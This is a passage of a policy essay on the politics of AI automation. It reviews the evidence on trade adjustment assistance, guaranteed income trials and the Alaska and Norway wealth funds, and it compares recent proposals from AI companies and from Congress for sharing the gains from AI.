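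AI is not needed to explain a general swing against the governing party. The president's party has lost seats in the House of Representatives at nearly every midterm election since the Second World War, and this time voters' real pay had stopped growing. Democratic challengers did win swing districts in Ohio, Wisconsin, Arizona and Pennsylvania where their side had run advertisements about AI, but finding out whether the advertisements helped would require comparing these districts with similar ones that saw none. If Republican areas voted for the local measures as readily as Democratic ones, however, the swing cannot explain support for them.

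### Lost work as a motive

The polls are reasonable evidence of anxiety, and the local measures are good evidence of opposition to building data centres. Neither includes data on whether the people involved had lost pay or work, so they can't show how much of the opposition came from economic harm. Unemployment was 4% at the time, and experienced workers in jobs exposed to AI had done about as well as other workers, so probably few of the people who voted against data centres had lost a job to AI.

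These voters may have been concerned about other people's prospects. Mamo met young union members in Michigan who feared spending years and borrowing money to learn skills that AI would make worthless, and Persily heard similar worries from programmers at Stanford. *The Politics of Jobless Prosperity* cites research by Stephen Ansolabehere, Marc Meredith and Erik Snowberg, who argue that voters judge the economy by how people like themselves are doing, and not only by their own finances or national statistics. A hiring slowdown among 22-year-olds could therefore affect how their parents vote long before it shows up in the unemployment rate, though many voters have no child of that age looking for office work.

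Precinct results could separate some of these motives. If fear for jobs mattered, then among precincts equally far from a proposed site and with similar increases in electricity bills, support for restrictions should be higher where more young people had trained for exposed occupations. If only distance and bills predicted the vote, the ballot measures would be more like fights over power stations and motorways, and would be poor evidence of resistance to automation. Surveying the same people about their pay, job search and vote, before and after AI reaches their occupation, would be better still, because precincts with many exposed graduates also contain retired homeowners, who are much more likely to vote.

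## Evidence on compensation, income guarantees and shared ownership

A government that wants to limit conflict over automation can replace lost income, make incomes more secure, or give people a share of the capital that benefits. Some such policies have left people better off without changing how they vote. The best evidence that help can calm voters comes from an American trade programme, which also made people angrier when it was slow.

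### Social spending and exposed voters

*Did state responses to automation matter for voters?* (Gingrich, 2019) found that compensating people who lose their jobs seemed to have little effect on whether exposed workers turned to the populist right. Rich countries spend very different amounts on this compensation, and if lost income were the main reason for the turn, generous benefits should prevent more of it.

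Gingrich's explanation is that automation causes both material losses, which push voters to the left, and a loss of status, which pushes them towards the populist right. Unemployment benefit can replace part of a machinist's pay but not the respect that came with the job. She therefore argues that governments should create new economic winners instead of only compensating the losers, which in practice would mean helping people into jobs they are proud of.

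Comparisons between countries can't show whether welfare spending reduces support for the populist right, because countries with large welfare states also differ in their party systems, immigration and unions. Many populist right parties now defend welfare spending, so a vote for them isn't necessarily a vote against benefits. Fetzer found that benefit cuts under British austerity increased support for the UK Independence Party. Voters may punish governments for taking away help they are used to but give them little credit for providing it. Social spending addresses lost income and some insecurity, but probably not lost status.

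### What retraining did for earnings

President Kennedy proposed Trade Adjustment Assistance (TAA) in the early 1960s to win support for lower tariffs. It offered retraining and extended unemployment benefits to people who lost their jobs because of trade. Leibenluft (2026), in *Lessons from past trade adjustment policies to support displaced workers*, describes how Congress repeatedly expanded and cut back the programme. The government approved none of the 26 petitions it received in the programme's first six years or so. Congress loosened the rules in 1974, tightened them in 1981, made the programme much more generous in 2009 and let it lapse in 2022.

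For decades, most evaluations found that TAA did little for workers. In the best-known one, published in 2012, the research firm Mathematica compared recipients with similar people who claimed only ordinary unemployment insurance. After four years the recipients earned almost as much as the comparison group, but they had lost so much income while training that Mathematica estimated a net cost to society of $53,802 per participant. Many recipients had finished training during the Great Recession, when few firms were hiring, and they may have differed from the comparison group in ways not recorded in the data.

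Hyman (2018), in *Can Displaced Labor Be Retrained?*, avoided the second problem by comparing workers whose petitions went to different investigators. The Department of Labor assigned petitions mostly according to which investigator had time, and some investigators approved far more than others, so workers with equally good cases had different chances of getting help. Suppose lenient investigators approve 80% of petitions and strict ones 60%, and workers assigned to lenient investigators go on to earn $10,000 more on average than those assigned to strict ones. Only a fifth of the workers assigned to lenient investigators owe their approval to that assignment, so approval must raise those workers' earnings by about $50,000 on average ($10,000 divided by 0.2).

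Those approval rates are invented, but $50,000 is close to the ten-year earnings gain Hyman found in records on about 300,000 workers. Trainees gave up around $10,000 while they studied. About a third of their later gain came from higher wages and the rest from working more. In areas with high unemployment, they were about 28 percentage points more likely to change industry and 20 points more likely to move to another local labour market. But the annual gain had disappeared by the tenth year, except in states where training lasted longer. Hyman estimates that the programme returned between 0% and 9.1% a year on its cost.

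TAA also offered workers over 50 wage insurance, which covered part of the gap between their old pay and their pay in a new job, up to $10,000. Hyman, Brian Kovak and Adam Leive compared people just above and just below the minimum age. Those who qualified were 8–17% more likely to be in work over the next two years and earned $18,000 more over four years. The extra tax they paid covered the cost of the insurance. Wage insurance suits people who could find work quickly but only at lower pay, and it gives them a reason to accept such work.

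### How help and delays affected votes

Several studies suggest that TAA reduced opposition to trade where workers received it. Leibenluft reports that Yotam Margalit found that in the 2004 presidential election, voters punished the governing party more for jobs lost to foreign competition than for other job losses. The effect was larger where the government had turned down more TAA applicants. Sung Eun Kim and Krzysztof Pelc found that counties with successful TAA petitions made fewer requests for protection from imports. In *Trump and trade* (2021), Melinda Ritchie and Hye Young You found that Donald Trump did slightly worse in 2016 in counties with higher TAA approval rates.

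Members of Congress may also have responded to Trade Adjustment Assistance (TAA). Lake and Millimet (2015), in *An Empirical Analysis of Trade-Related Redistribution*, estimate that the prospect of TAA money made free-trade agreements modestly easier to pass.

Counties with high approval rates may differ from others in ways that affect votes, so the most convincing political evidence again comes from the assignment of investigators. Balcázar and Lee (2025), in *Bureaucratic Constraints on Supporting International Integration*, measured how slow each of 192 investigators tended to be. The law gave them 40 days to decide, but in 2009 they took 153 days on average, and people could run out of benefits while they waited. In the quarter of counties with the strongest unions, an additional delay of about 100 days raised Trump's share of the 2016 vote by around 3 percentage points.

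Delays mattered more where unions were strong, probably because members tell one another how their applications are going. In surveys, slow decisions made union members, but not other people, more likely to disapprove of the president. Balcázar and Lee found no clear change in opinions about trade policy or immigration, so people seem to have been angry mainly at the government. The effect on votes was similar whether petitions eventually succeeded or failed, so getting help apparently did not make up for months of waiting.

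Trade Adjustment Assistance (TAA) reached far fewer workers than needed help. Leibenluft cites an estimate that Chinese imports eliminated up to two million American jobs in the early to mid-2000s. Between 2004 and 2006, TAA covered about 130,000 workers a year, and fewer than 50,000 a year entered training. Unions called it "burial insurance" because it paid out only after workers had lost their jobs.

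### From imports to automation

Hyman leaves open whether his results would carry over to automation. Proving the cause of a job loss would be much harder. A TAA investigator could ask a factory's customers whether they had switched to imports, but a bank that employs fewer analysts after buying AI software may also have lost business or hired too many people earlier. Nobody could file a petition over a job a firm never advertised, so the young people who seem to have been most affected by AI so far would get nothing. Skills learned in a two-year course might also lose value even faster if AI keeps improving.

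The political benefit may be smaller too. Di Tella and Rodrik's survey found that people wanted protection from imports much more when jobs had moved abroad than when machines had replaced workers. TAA may have influenced votes partly because trade had made people so angry.

Leibenluft would put most of the money into better support for everyone who loses a job, with extra help for those whom AI hits especially hard. If the money went mainly to people displaced by AI, a well-paid programmer who lost her job to AI could receive more than a cleaner whose employer went bankrupt. A programme like Leibenluft's addresses lost income but doesn't change who owns the machines. Good retraining may restore some status. The programme relieves insecurity only if people who still have jobs trust that they would get help quickly.

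### Guaranteed income and work

A guaranteed income doesn't require anyone to prove why they lost a job, because everyone in the programme receives the same regular payment whether or not they work. The most thorough American trial gave 1,000 people on low incomes $1,000 a month for three years, and gave 2,000 others $50 a month. Participants were aged 21 to 40, and the larger payment was about 40% of the average household's previous income.

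Vivalt, Rhodes and colleagues (2024), in *The Employment Effects of a Guaranteed Income*, found that recipients became 4.1 percentage points less likely to take part in the labour market. They worked one to two hours less a week, and their partners cut back by a similar amount. For every dollar a household received, its other income fell by about 28 cents compared with the control group. Recipients spent most of the extra time on leisure. They didn't find better jobs, and they reported greater wellbeing only in the first year.

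Dozens of smaller trials seem to contradict this result. *What Can We Learn from Guaranteed Basic Income Pilots* (Corinth and Mayhew, 2026) identified 122 American trials that began between 2017 and 2025. Thirty of them assigned people at random and reported effects on employment.

| Group of trials | Average effect on the share of people in work |
| --- | --- |
| All 30 | +0.8 points |
| The four with at least 500 recipients | −3.2 points |
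| The other 26 | +1.4 points |

*Guaranteed Income Pilots* (Landry, 2024) averages results across studies and concludes that the payments did not appreciably discourage work. But a simple average gives a trial with 100 recipients as much weight as one with 3,202, and four large trials included more than half of all the recipients. The trials that reported attrition also lost track of 37% of their participants on average. Vivalt and colleagues surveyed 96% of their participants at the end and checked the answers against employers' records, so their estimate of a modest fall in work deserves more weight.

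A German trial had better results. According to DIW Berlin's *Basic Income Pilot Project*, 122 people received €1,200 a month for three years from 2021, funded by about 140,000 private donors. The broadcaster DW reports that they kept working an average of 40 hours a week and were more likely than the control group to change jobs or begin studying. Jürgen Schupp, one of the researchers, says in the interview *Debunking the social hammock myth* that life satisfaction rose by 0.42 standard deviations and mental health by 0.35, and that both gains lasted throughout the trial. The interview was published by UBIE, a group that campaigns for basic income.

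With only 122 recipients, the German trial probably could not have detected a fall in employment as small as the American one. The trials also differed in their effects on wellbeing. Bohmann, Fiedler and colleagues, who ran the German trial, suggest that cash improves wellbeing when it gives people more control and lets them change their lives. German recipients saved more, slept better and saw more of their friends, while the Americans spent nearly all the money as it came in, perhaps because their low incomes left them less to spare.

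None of these trials tested what happens when everyone receives the money, when it is permanent or when jobs are disappearing. They show that cash can replace income, and it should reduce insecurity for as long as people expect it to continue. It probably can't replace everything a job provides, since a fifth of the workers in Jacobs's survey would have refused even 120% of their salary to stop working.

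### Why $36,000 changed few political opinions

*The Causal Effects of Income on Political Attitudes and Behavior* reports that, in the large American trial, receiving $36,000 over three years did not make people more likely to vote. Their policy views, trust in government and support for democracy hardly changed. There was some evidence that recipients came to see work as more important, including as a condition for receiving government help.

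One of the few exceptions was that recipients felt slightly warmer towards their state's governor, who had nothing to do with the payments. *Key Findings*, by OpenResearch, which ran the study, suggests that the money improved recipients' mood and that they gave politicians some of the credit. It also notes that earlier studies found political effects from government payments. People may react less to the money than to the belief that a government helped or harmed them, which fits the anger over TAA delays.

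The trial is therefore weak evidence about compensation for automation. A charity chose the recipients by lottery, and they had not necessarily lost anything they could blame on a company or the state. Three years may also be too short for effects to appear. *Family Income and the Intergenerational Transmission of Voting Behavior*, by Randall Akee and co-authors, studied families who received regular cash payments and found that children from the poorer families became more likely to vote as adults.

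### Alaska's dividend and Norway's fund

Unlike compensation, a public fund makes citizens joint owners of capital. In 1976 Alaskans amended their constitution to put at least a quarter of the state's oil and mineral royalties into a Permanent Fund, which invests in shares, bonds and property around the world. Each year since 1982, almost every resident, including children, has received an equal dividend. The payment was $1,606 in 2019, $3,284 in 2022 and $1,000 in 2025, when the fund was worth more than $80 billion.

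An equal payment means much more to a poor family than to a rich one. Matthew Berman and Random Reamey estimated in *Permanent Fund Dividends and Poverty in Alaska* (2016) that the state's dividend, which is the same for every recipient, kept 15,000 to 25,000 Alaskans out of poverty each year. Damon Jones and Ioana Marinescu found no fall in overall employment from the dividend, although more people worked part-time.

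Alaskans have strongly defended the dividend. In 1999 more than 80% of voters rejected a plan to spend some of the fund's earnings on government. When oil revenue collapsed, Governor Bill Walker cut the 2016 dividend by about half, and the state's supreme court ruled that legislators could decide the amount each year. Mike Dunleavy won the governorship in 2018 after promising larger payments, then made deep cuts to public services. The dividend gave people a stake in the fund, but it also put their payments in competition with schools and universities for the same money. It illustrates the commitment problem because the constitution protects the fund's capital but not the payment.

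The Norwegian state taxes oil companies' profits at 78%, owns stakes in the fields and puts its oil income into a fund that invests only abroad. At the end of 2025 the fund held about 21 trillion kroner (roughly $2 trillion), or more than 3.5 million kroner per resident. Governments aim to spend no more than about 3% of it a year, through the ordinary budget rather than direct payments to residents. Norway had strong unions and a broad welfare state before the fund grew large, so the country's low income inequality can't be credited to the fund. Norwegians argue over how much to spend and which companies to own, but the main parties accept the fund itself.

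The arithmetic of ownership is simple. If a fund owns a fraction f of all capital and pays its income out equally, a household receives

$$\text{income} = w + f\,c + (1-f)\,c\,s$$

where w is its wage, c is average capital income and s is its private capital relative to the average. In the first section's example, automation raised the income of a household in the top tenth from 6.2 to 8.5 times that of other households. A fund that owned a fifth of the capital would bring the ratio back to 6.2. This assumes that the fund acquired its shares from existing owners without paying for them. If the government borrowed to buy them, it would have to subtract the interest.

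### Why oil is easier to share than AI profits

Alaska and Norway already owned the oil, so they could charge companies for extracting it. AI companies' profits belong to their shareholders, so a government that wants some of that money has to tax the profits or buy shares. An oil field also can't move abroad, and officials can count the barrels. Profits from AI may appear at a chipmaker, a cloud company or a bank that uses the software, and companies can shift them between countries.

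In Jackson and Kanik's model, a company with a monopoly on AI at first earns too little to compensate the workers it displaces, even if the government taxes all its profit. The government must also tax the well-paid people who build AI, until AI improves and the profits become large enough. A fund would take even longer to compensate workers, because it has to build up capital before it can pay much out.

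However, a fund doesn't have to depend on AI companies. Norway's owns shares in thousands of firms, including the big technology companies, so it gains if AI raises profits at any of them. But even a very large fund would pay modest dividends. American after-tax profits are about $4 trillion a year, so a fund entitled to a tenth of them could pay each adult around $1,500, about as much as Alaska's dividend. That would partly address unequal ownership and, unlike the bonuses at Samsung, would reach people who don't work for AI companies, but it wouldn't replace a lost salary.

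### Proposals from 2025 and 2026

AI companies have made some of the most ambitious proposals. *The Politics of Jobless Prosperity* describes policy papers from Anthropic in October 2025 and OpenAI in April 2026. In 2025, Congress had already created investment accounts for children, with $1,000 from the government for each child born between 2025 and 2028.

| Proposal | Sponsor | What it would answer | Main objection |
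| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Public wealth fund | OpenAI, Anthropic | Unequal ownership | Slow to grow, and someone has to pay for it |
| Higher taxes on capital gains, company profits and AI returns | OpenAI | Lost income, if the money goes to workers | Owners may invest less or move profits abroad |
| Tax on robots or computing power | OpenAI (robots), Anthropic (computing) | Insecurity, by slowing replacement | Also penalises machines that help workers |
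| Automation Adjustment Assistance | Anthropic | Lost income | Hard to prove that AI cost someone a job |
| 32-hour week without loss of pay | OpenAI | Insecurity, by spreading work | Raises hourly labour costs by 25% |
| Investment accounts for children | US Congress | Unequal ownership | Small, and richer families can add more |

Joao Guerreiro, Sergio Rebelo and Pedro Teles argue in *Should Robots Be Taxed?* (2022) for a robot tax that lasts only until today's routine workers retire. Arnaud Costinot and Iván Werning (2023) put the best rate for such a tax at a few per cent. Jackson and Kanik find that the right path for taxes depends on the government's goal. If it only wants to keep displaced workers as well off as they were before AI, the tax rate on people who build AI can rise at first and then fall, because a growing economy makes the same compensation cheaper. If it wants everyone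 to gain equally, the rate has to keep rising. Their model assumes that taxes don't affect how much people work.

*The Politics of Jobless Prosperity* objects that companies responsible for the disruption can't write the settlement themselves. It argues that lasting social contracts, such as the New Deal, came out of conflict with organised groups, and that people who lose their jobs will demand much more than the companies now offer, including bans on AI in some industries. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has said the answer will involve "taxes on people like me", but a company's support for a tax in principle doesn't commit it to any particular bill.

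The essay instead proposes that AI companies commit now to sharing profits if unemployment rises by a set amount. This would cost them nothing if the job losses never came, and a binding contract would be more credible than a promise. But a trigger based on unemployment would not have activated in 2026, when unemployment was 4%, even though the labour share was at a record low. A trigger based on a falling labour share would tend to miss job losses in recessions, because that share usually rises then.
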